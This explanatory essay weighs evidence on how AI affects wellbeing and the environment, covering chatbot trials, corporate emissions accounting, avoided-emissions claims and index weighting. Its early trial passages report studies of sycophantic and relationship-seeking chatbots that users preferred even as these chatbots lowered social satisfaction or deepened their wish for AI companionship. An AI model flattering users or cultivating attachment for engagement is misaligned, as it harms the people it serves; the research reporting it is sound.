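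In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions whose conversational style ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version, which the participants talked to every weekday for four weeks.

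At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to four points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Because their desire for more had grown as their enjoyment faded, an indicator based on demand would have exaggerated the benefit.

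The warm versions made no clear difference to emotional health, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This is precise for psychology, but if life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.05 standard deviations is 0.1 points, twice the gain that was worth £650 million in the earlier example.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks in its longest experiment. Some had no assigned chatbot, while the others had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three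 styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

Like Marta, these users preferred a product that may have made another part of their lives less satisfying. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Ibrahim and colleagues treated social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome and chose dilemmas in which uncritical support was likely to do harm.

### Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot

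Two large trials compared people who were given an AI chatbot with people who weren't, and reached opposite results. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a French trial registered in January as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial in Mexico of Mindsurf, a mental health app.

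| | France | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12,365 adults | 1,964 women with mild to severe distress |
| AI | Any chatbot the participant chose | An app with a chatbot trained on therapy techniques, a mood diary and guided exercises |
| Task | At least one personal conversation a day | None; participants used the app as they liked |
| Comparison group | Carried on as usual | Waited six months for the app |
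| Length | 28 days | Six months |
| Loneliness or isolation | Rose | Fell by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| Other outcomes | Life satisfaction fell, and people ate more dinners alone | Mental health improved by 0.29 standard deviations |

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the French participants enjoyed their conversations. If the researchers had asked only about enjoyment, they would have reported a success and missed the harm. But the trial measured the effect of assigning people a daily conversation, which may differ from the effect of choosing one. The comparison group also had no similar task, so the harm could have come from dwelling on personal matters every day, with or without AI.

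*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* describes a two-week trial with 296 first-term university students. Some texted a supportive chatbot every day, some texted a randomly chosen student, and others wrote a one-sentence journal entry. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that texting another student reduced loneliness, while the chatbot did no better than the journal. The chatbot did improve students' mood right after a conversation. This fits with experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review, in which AI companions reduced momentary loneliness over a day and a week.

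In two of the trials without a chatbot-free group, people who had personal conversations with general-purpose chatbots also fared slightly worse than those in the comparison groups. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people with personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who could talk about anything. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed their emotions finished the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics. These effects are small, and both trials used models that are now old, but the results suggest that confiding in a chatbot daily may not be good for people, even if they find it pleasant.

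The Mexican app combined a chatbot with directions to exercises and routines. Women who had the app slept about ten minutes longer a night, exercised more and were more likely to see a therapist. Angelucci and colleagues also found 27% fewer cases of severe depression. Participants knew whether they had the app and mostly reported their own symptoms, which could inflate the results, although the researchers found no sign that participants were trying to please them. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot rather than the exercises.

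Angelucci and colleagues convert the gain into DALYs. The app cut the share of women with at least moderate depression by 12 percentage points for half a year, and moderate depression has a disability weight of 0.396:

0.12 × 0.5 × 0.396 ≈ 0.024 DALYs averted per woman

At $100,000 per DALY, that is worth about $2,400, against a cost of $6. This ratio of nearly 400 to one is generous, because it counts every woman who drops below the cut-off as fully recovered, even if her symptoms eased only slightly. But even at a tenth of that value, the benefit would be about 40 times the cost.

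The trial also shows why use is a poor indicator of benefit. The share of women with access who used the app fell from 82% in the first week to about 10% after six months, but the improvement in mental health lasted. Giving some women an extra three months of access increased their use by 39% but did not improve their mental health further. A company that judged the app by its active users would have called it a failure and might have redesigned it to increase use.

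### Whether people's ratings can be trusted

One objection to asking people how they feel is that they adapt to their circumstances. A nurse whose software saves her an hour a day may be delighted in January and take it for granted by June. More troublingly, people may adapt to deprivation. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. The widows may have learned to expect less, since they were probably not so much healthier than the widowers.

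Defenders of life satisfaction as a measure answer that people don't adapt to everything. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Andrew Clark, Ed Diener and colleagues used a long-running German survey and found that people largely returned to their earlier satisfaction after marriage or the death of a spouse, but that unemployed men did not. If an AI system puts people out of work, surveys could therefore detect the drop in their satisfaction for years.

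If the nurse's pleasure does fade, a hedonist would say that part of the benefit has gone, and a WELLBY calculation can include the decline as long as the evaluator keeps asking her. A gain of 0.2 points that lasts three months is worth 0.05 WELLBYs, the same as a gain of 0.05 points that lasts a year. Repeated questions don't help with the widows, whose low expectations are part of the problem, so an evaluator also needs indicators that don't depend on expectations, such as a medical examination.

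Another objection is that a 7 may not mean the same thing in Japan as in Brazil. Gary King and colleagues addressed this in 2004 with anchoring vignettes, which are short stories about imaginary people. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government, and the Chinese respondents rated their own say higher. But when both groups rated the same imaginary citizens, the Chinese respondents also gave higher ratings to those with very little influence. After the researchers corrected for this, the Mexican respondents had the higher ratings of their own say.

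Randomised trials avoid much of the difficulty. If French people rarely give scores at the top of the scale, that applies to both the treatment and control groups, so the difference between them is still informative. The problem returns when someone adds up WELLBYs from different countries, because this means assuming that a point is worth the same everywhere.

It also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 matters as much as the step from 7 to 8. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald's *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022) provides indirect support for treating the steps as roughly equal. In data from three countries, the less satisfied people were with a job, home or partner, the more likely they were to leave, and the relationship was close to linear.

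AI could cause a less familiar problem by changing what people mean by their survey answers. Ibrahim and colleagues think a flattering chatbot may raise the standard by which people judge their friends. If so, people could give their friends lower scores even when the friends are as kind as before. A hedonist would count this as a loss if people enjoyed their friends less. An objective-list theorist would ask whether the friendships themselves had got worse, which an evaluator could investigate by asking the friends.

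### Frameworks for choosing indicators

In 2020, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7010-2020, a recommended practice for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human wellbeing. It covers areas such as health, work, community and life satisfaction. Under it, developers consult the people affected, choose indicators, collect data and improve the system in response. In *A call for a critical look at the metrics for success*, Rakova (2020) describes it as practical guidance for programmers, engineers and managers who want to look beyond growth and productivity. Following the practice makes it harder to overlook a whole area of life, but it is voluntary, and a developer can follow it without saying in advance what result would count as failure.

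The OECD's wellbeing framework covers 11 areas of people's current lives, including income, housing, safety, social connections and work-life balance. It also tracks the natural, human, social and economic resources that future wellbeing depends on, and reports inequalities as well as averages. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, United Nations member states asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP, and an expert group led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig began work on them in 2025.

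One advantage of national indicators like these is that AI companies don't collect them, but they are too coarse to judge a single product. If an assistant raised life satisfaction by 0.05 points for a million people in a country of 50 million, the national average would rise by only 0.001. An evaluator can instead ask the same questions in a trial.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a measure with AI particularly in mind. They start from a flourishing scale by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which asks people about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Their own version has six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. A weighted sum of these gives a flourishing score, F, and the "return on flourishing" is the change in F divided by the resources invested,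 C:

RoF = ΔF ÷ C

One proposal uses the hypothetical example of a company whose AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, while its workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense of meaning. An ordinary business case would justify the project. Under the proposal, the company would have to redesign it, because a good overall result does not make up for a serious loss in one dimension. Another suggestion is to introduce the AI at different times in comparable parts of the company, so that the parts still without it serve as a comparison group.

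That design is better than Ruan and colleagues' expanded formula, which subtracts the earlier flourishing score from the later one. They write that the change should be measured against what would otherwise have happened, but the formula only compares before and after. Dividing flourishing by cost can also favour small projects. A project that costs $1,000 and produces 10 units of flourishing returns 0.01 units per dollar, while one that costs $1 million and produces 5,000 units returns 0.005, although it does 500 times as much good.

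Some of the suggested indicators are ambiguous too. Ruan and colleagues list divorce rates among the signs of relational wellbeing, but a rise may mean more people can afford to leave a bad marriage. They say nobody has yet validated the framework in a trial or calibrated its weights, and they don't want an AI system to maximise the score on its own. For now, its dimensions are most useful as a checklist.

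The planetary dimension fits least well with the others. Its indicators include greenhouse gas emissions, the health of forests and how connected to nature people feel. A data centre could warm a river enough to kill its fish without changing how connected to nature people nearby feel, so an evaluator would have to measure the river's condition directly.

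## Ecological indicators

Most published environmental figures for AI measure what a company uses or emits, such as electricity or carbon dioxide, but not the effects on rivers, forests or the climate. Checking the condition of a river that receives water from a data centre, for example, means taking the river's temperature above and below the outlet and counting the fish.

### What can be counted

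| Indicator | Usual unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Watt-hours (Wh) | Whether the electricity came from coal or wind |
| Greenhouse gases | Grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (gCO₂e), which weights each gas by its warming effect | Every other kind of damage |
| Water | Litres evaporated or otherwise not returned | Whether the area is wet or dry |
| Minerals | Kilograms of antimony equivalent, which weights each material by its scarcity | Pollution at the mine |
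| Land | Hectares | What lived there before |
| Electronic waste | Tonnes of discarded equipment | How much of it recyclers recover, and how safely |
| Species | Animals and plants counted at a site | Why the numbers changed |

Improving one indicator can worsen another. For example, switching a data centre in a dry region from evaporative cooling to air cooling saves water but usually uses more electricity.

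The result for even a single indicator depends on how the company counts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a useful example because Ernst & Young reviewed its 2025 figures in an *Independent Accountants' Review Report* dated June 2026. The firm gave limited assurance, meaning it made far fewer checks than a full examination requires and found nothing that needed correcting.

A company can report the energy used by a single prompt or by all its operations. Google puts the energy for a typical text prompt at 0.24 Wh, about what a television uses in nine seconds. Alphabet's total for the year was 44 million megawatt-hours. To use that much, people would have to send about 500 billion text prompts a day, or 60 for every person on Earth. Most of the energy must go to other things, such as training models, generating video and running YouTube, so the figure for one prompt is almost useless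 for estimating the total.

Emissions figures also depend on whether they cover only a company's own operations or include its suppliers. Alphabet's operations emitted 2.9 million tonnes of CO₂e, but its total was 18.8 million including indirect sources such as chip factories. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), Google's chief sustainability officer highlights a 2% fall in operational emissions, which are about 15% of that total. Supply-chain emissions rose by 25%. *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (Axios, 2026) puts the overall increase at 18%, while *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026) puts it at 16%. The two figures may cover different sources, since Google publishes a narrower total alongside the full one.

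Aggregate figures can hide local damage. Alphabet consumed 10.9 billion gallons of water in 2025, and Google estimates that its conservation projects replenished 7.7 billion. But water restored in one river basin does not help a town in another basin whose wells are running dry.

### Two ways to count electricity

Location-based accounting multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions of the local grids. Market-based accounting gives the company credit for clean electricity it has contracted to buy. The two methods give very different results for Alphabet's electricity and other purchased energy in 2025:

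| Region | Location-based (million tonnes CO₂e) | Market-based (million tonnes CO₂e) |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.7 | 0.8 |
| Asia Pacific | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| World | 15.1 | 2.8 |

Market-based accounting rewards companies for paying for new wind and solar farms, some of which nobody would otherwise have built. But Alphabet matches its renewable electricity purchases to its consumption over a whole year, so a data centre can use gas-fired power at night and still count as renewable. Ernst & Young also warn that, outside Europe, two customers may be claiming the same clean electricity.

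Location-based accounting has the opposite fault of giving a company no particular credit for a wind farm that exists only because of its contract. Neither method measures how much a data centre changed emissions, which depends on the power stations that generated more, were built or were kept open because of it.

Readers need to see both market-based and location-based emissions, because the choice between them can reverse a trend. Axios reports that Google's electricity-related emissions fell by 3% in 2025 while its electricity use rose by 37%. That emissions figure is market-based. Location-based emissions could have fallen only if Google's mix of grids had become at least 27% cleaner in a single year (1 − 1/1.37), which is very unlikely.

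### Google's prompt and Mistral's reply

In 2025, two companies published environmental footprints for their chatbots. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) used power readings from the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) summarises a life-cycle analysis of the French company's Large 2 model. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the analysis with France's ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it.

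| | Google | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt, May 2025 | Reply of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not given |
| Greenhouse gases | 0.03 gCO₂e | 1.14 gCO₂e |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Minerals | Not given | 0.16 mg antimony equivalent |
| Electricity accounting | Market-based | Location-based |
| Making the hardware | Included | Included, partly approximated |
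| Training | Excluded | In a separate total for the model |
| Users' devices | Excluded | Excluded |

Mistral's reply appears to emit nearly 40 times as much as Google's prompt. Part of that gap is accounting. Google multiplies its energy by a market-based factor of 94 g per kilowatt-hour, then adds 0.010 g for the hardware:

0.00024 kWh × 94 g/kWh + 0.010 g ≈ 0.033 g

Elsworth and colleagues also give Google's location-based factor, 345 g per kilowatt-hour:

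0.00024 kWh × 345 g/kWh + 0.010 g ≈ 0.093 g

On that basis, Mistral's figure is about 12 times Google's. The remaining difference could come from longer answers, a larger model, dirtier electricity or less efficient machines, and the published figures aren't enough to separate these causes. Mistral found that a model's footprint is roughly proportional to its size, and the typical Gemini prompt may go to a fairly small model.

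The water figures are even less comparable, because Google counts the water its data centres consume for cooling, while Mistral's life-cycle figure also includes water used upstream, such as in making servers.

Google also reports a median, but total energy use can only be calculated from the average. It ranks its models by their average energy per prompt and reports the figure for the model that answers the middle prompt. This is a reasonable estimate of the energy an ordinary prompt uses. But if 90 of every 100 prompts used 0.24 Wh and the other ten, for video or long chains of reasoning, used 100 times as much, the median would still be 0.24 Wh, while the average would be 2.6 Wh.

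Google's method gives a higher figure than a narrower approach common in earlier research, which counts only the specialised AI chips at the most efficient data centres. That approach would have given 0.10 Wh, because it leaves out ordinary processors, idle machines and cooling.

Leaving out training is a bigger gap. By January 2025, after 18 months, Mistral's Large 2 had a total footprint of 20,400 tonnes of CO₂e. That would be about 20 g per reply if it had written a billion replies by then, or 2 g if it had written ten billion, but Mistral has not disclosed the number. For Gemini, neither the number of prompts nor the training footprint is public.

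Each company offers its own method as a model for the industry. Mistral AI followed general standards for life-cycle analysis and a French methodology for "frugal AI", but noted that no standard existed for language models specifically. It suggests that developers might have to publish both the total impact of training and the added impact of each reply. That would help, provided they also used both kinds of electricity accounting and tested their models on the same set of questions. Alphabet's reviewed figures for 2025 include both kinds of accounting, but they combine AI with everything else the company does.

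### Cleaner prompts and a larger total

If the energy per prompt halves and people send three times as many prompts, total energy rises by half:

½ × 3 = 1.5

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and data centres as a whole used 17% more. The IEA expects data centres' total use to roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, when it would be about 3% of the world's electricity.

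If AI did only one kind of task, a tenfold fall in energy per task and a 50% rise in total energy would mean 15 times as many tasks (1.5 ÷ 0.1). The main developers reported only about three times as many active users. The difference probably came from more frequent use, training, and requests for video, reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text requests.

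Economists use the word rebound for savings that disappear because efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose prompts use 100 units of energy and engineers halve the energy per prompt, expecting to save 50 units. If cheaper prompts lead people to send 20% more, total use is 60 units, so the saving is 40 and the rebound is 20%. If people instead send three times as many, total use rises by 50 units to 150, and the rebound is 200%.

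Suppose engineers halve the energy used per prompt, the number of prompts triples, and total energy use rises from 100 units to 150. If people tripled their use because of the efficiency gain, the gain added 50 units. If use would have tripled anyway, perhaps because the models got better, the total would have reached 300 units without the gain, so the engineers saved 150. Measured energy use is the same in both cases, so neither the higher total nor the lower energy per prompt proves whether the efficiency gain helped.

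Brandt writes that efficiency and clean energy avoided more than 58 million tonnes of CO₂e at Google in 2025, and that the company's footprint would otherwise have been five times larger. Google's estimate compares its footprint with a scenario in which it took no action. If that scenario assumes the same amount of computing, the estimate overstates the saving, because Google would be unlikely to run as much AI on machines that needed several times the electricity.

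### Claims of avoided emissions

AI can also reduce emissions elsewhere, for example by shortening lorry routes. The net effect is:

net reduction = emissions without the AI − emissions with it − the AI's own footprint

The second term should include rebound, the extra use that follows when a service becomes cheaper. Suppose a delivery firm emits 1,000 tonnes a year, and routing software shortens its journeys by 10%, cutting emissions to 900 tonnes. Deliveries become cheaper, customers order more, and driving increases by 4%, which raises emissions to 936 tonnes. If the software's own footprint is 5 tonnes, the net reduction is 59 tonnes. If the company ignored the extra orders, it would claim a reduction of 95 tonnes.

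According to Brandt, nine Google products helped others cut their emissions by an estimated 41 million tonnes in 2025, roughly three times Google's own emissions. That ratio uses Google's narrower total for its own emissions. It falls to 2.2 against the 18.8 million tonnes that the accountants reviewed, and to 1.3 with location-based electricity. The accountants' conclusion does not cover the savings. *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, by theheartoftech, adds that Google acknowledges nobody has independently verified the data.

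One of the nine products is Solar API, which uses aerial images to estimate how much electricity a roof could generate. Google claimed in 2025 that it would help partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes, about 6,000 times the emissions from running it. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) examined this claim. The footnotes showed that the 6 million tonnes were the whole saving from the solar panels, including those that people would have installed without the tool. The formula should include only the saving from panels installed because of the tool. Even if the tool caused just 2% of the installations, the saving would be 120,000 tonnes, still about 120 times the roughly 1,000 tonnes emitted by running it. The tool may well be good for the climate, but the published number doesn't measure its effect.

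Better evidence comes from trials that measure results both with and without AI. In 2016, DeepMind reported that its software had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by up to 40%, and that consumption rose again when engineers switched the software off. In 2023, Google and American Airlines reported on 70 test flights whose pilots used AI forecasts to avoid air where contrails form. These thin clouds behind aircraft trap heat. The flights produced 54% fewer contrails than comparable flights but used about 2% more fuel because of rerouting. However, contrails are only a proxy for warming, the sample was small, and the companies ran the test themselves.

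### The claim of 5 to 10% by 2030

Google has said that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, about as much as the European Union emits. The claim has a quantity and a date, which most claims of benefit lack. Google was still citing it in April 2025, in policy proposals to the EU. Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from its experience with clients. Clients who hire consultants to cut emissions are probably more motivated and better equipped than the average firm, so their results are a poor basis for a global forecast.

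The world emits roughly 55 billion tonnes of CO₂e a year, so 5%, the bottom of the range, is about 2.75 billion. The 41 million tonnes that Google claims for its products are less than 0.1% of the world total and would have to grow almost seventyfold to reach that level, though other companies' products would also count.

The IEA is more cautious. It estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of global final energy consumption by 2035, but only if companies and governments remove the barriers to adoption. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4% in the same year. The two estimates may not be directly comparable, but they are similar in size, so growth could cancel most or all of the savings. Data centres themselves look like a smaller part of the problem, accounting for about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in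 2035.

Joshi also reviewed 154 claims of climate benefit in eight documents from Google, Microsoft, the IEA and academic authors. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Joshi traced an IEA report's claim that AI could halve wasted building materials to the website of a company that sells cost estimates. Joshi found no case of a consumer chatbot causing a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. Of the 154 claims, 150 concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as weather prediction or image recognition, though this category also includes chatbots with narrow training data.

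That division matters because generative AI accounts for most of the expected growth in AI's energy use. David Rolnick, who researches AI and climate, argues that we can have the AI that helps the climate without the AI that uses so much energy. If he is right, a chatbot company can't count the emissions saved by someone else's wind forecasts against its own. A defender could reply that the two kinds of AI share chips and methods, and that general-purpose models may yet speed up research on batteries or solar cells. The second claim is a prediction that someone could register and test.

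The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels published the review, which concludes that a net climate benefit is "utterly implausible". The review's method does not support a conclusion that strong, because a claim without a citation can still be true, and Joshi acknowledges that many of the examples include measured reductions. The 5 to 10% claim is best described as unsupported.

### Absolute limits

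Every saving described so far is measured against a baseline, such as last year's emissions per prompt or a world without AI, but warming depends on total emissions. Elsworth and colleagues report a 44-fold fall in emissions per prompt over a year, yet Google's overall emissions still rose.

Planetary boundaries are an attempt to state absolute limits. Scientists identified nine processes that keep the Earth stable and estimated how far people can disturb each one before the risk of lasting damage rises. According to PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, the world is now beyond seven of the nine. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, lists them by severity:

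- The high-risk zone contains climate change, damage to living ecosystems, flows of nutrients such as nitrogen, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals.
- Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk.

The ozone layer and airborne particles are still within their limits, but We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) notes that the global figure for particles can hide unsafe levels in some regions. The global figure for water can hide regional problems too. Each boundary reflects a judgement about acceptable risk, so crossing one doesn't mean that collapse has begun.

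A global limit is hard to apply to one company, because someone has to decide the company's share. Suppose the world agrees to emit no more than 20 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in some future year, down from 55 billion. A hypothetical AI company emits 20 million tonnes, produces 0.2% of the world's economic output and employs 200,000 of the world's eight billion people.

| Rule for dividing the limit | The company's share | Result |
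|---|---|---|
| Economic output | 40 million tonnes | It could double its emissions |
| Current emissions | 7.3 million tonnes | It must cut them by 64% |
| Number of employees | 0.5 million tonnes | It must cut them by 97.5% |

Dividing by output favours companies that produce a lot for each tonne, but it assumes that anything people pay for justifies the emissions. Dividing by current emissions is practical, but it rewards the companies that polluted most. Dividing by number of employees reflects the idea that everyone has an equal claim on the atmosphere, but it ignores the users a company serves. A company that could choose among these rules after seeing this table would have no reason to cut its emissions.

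Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) explains that the ozone layer is healing because governments agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying it. A complete ban is another way to defend a limit, and it removes the need to work out what each company may fairly emit. Governments can't ban electricity, but they can cap total emissions and make companies buy permits. Without such a cap, an evaluator can at least hold a company to an absolute target it set for itself and to local limits, such as a maximum river temperature.

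### Whether nature matters in itself

Planetary boundaries mark out a "safe operating space for humanity", so they protect nature at least partly for people's sake. Many philosophers think this leaves out the value nature has apart from people. In 1973, Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth, who destroys every other living thing just before dying. This seems wrong to most people, even though no human is left to suffer from it. One reply is that we are condemning the person's cruelty or pitying the animals, not recognising a value in forests or species themselves.

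The answer affects what an evaluator counts. Suppose warm water from the data centre drives native trout out of the river, carp replace them, and more people buy fishing permits because carp are easier to catch.

| What matters | Indicator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nature's use to people | Income from fishing permits | Better |
| The welfare of animals that can feel | Signs of stress, injury and early death among the fish | Unclear |
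| Species and ecosystems themselves | Number of native trout | Worse |

Trout counts matter even to someone who cares only about people, because a river with fewer native species may be less able to recover from a drought, and people may later miss the trout. But losing a species does not always harm people, so a claim to benefit humanity could be true even if the river lost one. Putting a price on the trout would not settle whether they matter apart from their value to people, because a price based on what people will pay assumes that human preferences determine their worth. The evaluator can report the number of trout beside the income from permits, each in its own unit.

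AI can help count animals. Brandt mentions SpeciesNet, a Google model that identifies more than 2,000 kinds of animal in photographs from motion-triggered cameras with over 94% accuracy. But animals benefit only if someone uses the counts to protect them, for example by making the data centre cool its water before the trout are gone.

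## Combining gains, losses and risks into a verdict

An evaluator can report the number of trout in a river beside the income from fishing permits, but a town council deciding whether a data centre may expand has to weigh one against the other. The council could use a composite index, which combines weighted indicators into a single number, or a dashboard, which keeps them separate. It could also set floors, which are minimum levels for some indicators, so that gains on others cannot make up for a shortfall.

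### Averages and weak spots

The best-known composite index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines a country's health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how. UNDP first puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1. Life expectancy runs from 20 years to 85, so Benin, at 60.8 years, gets:

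(60.8 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20) ≈ 0.628

Benin scores 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. UNDP uses the logarithm of income because an extra dollar does less for people who already have high incomes.

Until 2010, the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. Since then it has been their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
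|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Benin: 0.628, 0.396, 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.515 | 0.396 |

The two invented profiles have the same arithmetic mean, but the uneven one has a lower geometric mean. Benin's scores are closer together, so changing the formula makes little difference. It would matter more for an AI tutor that greatly raised test scores and saved teachers time but made pupils lose sleep.

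Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, shows that both means come from one general formula. For scores a, b and c:

index = [(a^(1−1/σ) + b^(1−1/σ) + c^(1−1/σ)) ÷ 3]^(1 ÷ (1−1/σ))

The number σ sets how easily a high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another. The formula approaches the arithmetic mean as σ grows without limit and the geometric mean as σ approaches 1. As σ approaches 0, only the lowest score counts. The choice of σ expresses how much we care about balance between dimensions, so data can't settle it. Fleurbaey favours a value of 1 or lower, since a high income is little use to someone who dies young.

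### The price of a year of life

Any index that combines income with life expectancy implies a rate of exchange between them. With the current HDI formula, the extra income per person that makes up for losing one year of life expectancy is approximately:

Y × ln(Y ÷ 100) ÷ (L − 20)

In the formula Y × ln(Y ÷ $100) ÷ L, Y is income per person in dollars, $100 is the bottom of the income scale, and L is life expectancy. For Benin, this gives $3,806 × ln(38.06) ÷ 40.8, or about $340.

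Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of a year of life in the 2010 HDI: $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year would therefore have raised its HDI. Zimbabwe's income was just above the bottom of the scale, so its income score was close to zero, and a geometric mean is very sensitive to small changes in a score that low.

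Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi also criticized the index, drawing on Ravallion's work. Rodríguez (2010), head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* that they had misread it. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities in Sen's sense and does not put a value on lives, and that the huge differences in the trade-off rates show only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. Ravallion (2010) answered in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that UNDP had changed the formula precisely because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it could hardly call the new ones irrelevant.

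Fleurbaey has a better defence, which is that a year of life is worth more to people who are healthy and have enough money. An extra year can therefore reasonably add more to Italy's score than to Zimbabwe's. This doesn't imply that saving Italians is more urgent, because we can also give priority to people who are worse off. Fleurbaey's argument justifies a lower figure for Zimbabwe, though hardly one as low as 51 cents.

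A government trying to raise its HDI would have a reason to treat the index's rates of exchange as prices, even if Rodríguez is right that UNDP never meant them that way. So would an AI company whose managers earned bonuses for raising a wellbeing index. Anyone who publishes an index should therefore publish these rates too. Fixing a bad rate can cause other problems. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the type of index Ravallion prefers has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly.

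### When the weights decide the ranking

Weights can also decide which AI model comes out on top. The ImpactBench team scored ten chatbots on how often they avoided harmful behaviour with simulated users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues first counted every conversation equally, then recalculated the scores so that each of the 25 benchmarks with harm criteria counted equally. These were the top four:

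| Model | Equal weight per conversation | Equal weight per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |

Luna and Sonnet swapped places when the weighting changed, even though all the verdicts stayed the same. Both weightings sound fair, but they differ greatly in how much large benchmarks count. Two large benchmarks supply 183 of the 349 harm criteria, so they determine about half of the first score but only 8% of the second. The second weighting counts a benchmark with one harm criterion as much as a benchmark with 109.

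Terra came first and DeepSeek V4 Flash last under both weightings. But Terra led Luna by only 0.2 percentage points on helpful behaviour, and leaving out either of the two large benchmarks put Luna ahead on that measure.

Sensitivity analysis means recalculating a result under other reasonable choices. Rankings sometimes change little under it. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment banking work, tripled the weight of each category of criteria in turn, and no model moved more than one place.

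A sensitivity analysis is most useful when it shows where the verdict changes. Suppose one AI tutor scores 8 for learning and 4 for pupils' wellbeing, while a rival scores 5 and 6. If learning has weight w and wellbeing has the rest, the first tutor wins when:

8w + 4(1 − w) > 5w + 6(1 − w), which means w > 0.4

A school can then skip the question of the exact weight and ask only whether learning deserves more than 40%.

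Evaluators should fix the main weights before they see any scores. If three products are each best at something different, every maker can find weights that put its own product first. Evaluators should also fix the top and bottom of each scale in advance, since moving either one changes how much each point is worth. Equal weights are also a choice, and under them, splitting "health" into "sleep" and "exercise" would double health's weight relative to each other category.

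### Keeping the indicators separate

Dashboards avoid many of these problems because nobody has to convert non-monetary outcomes into dollars. Governments increasingly use them. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, welcome a new United Nations framework that offers a dashboard, and the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on 59 measures.

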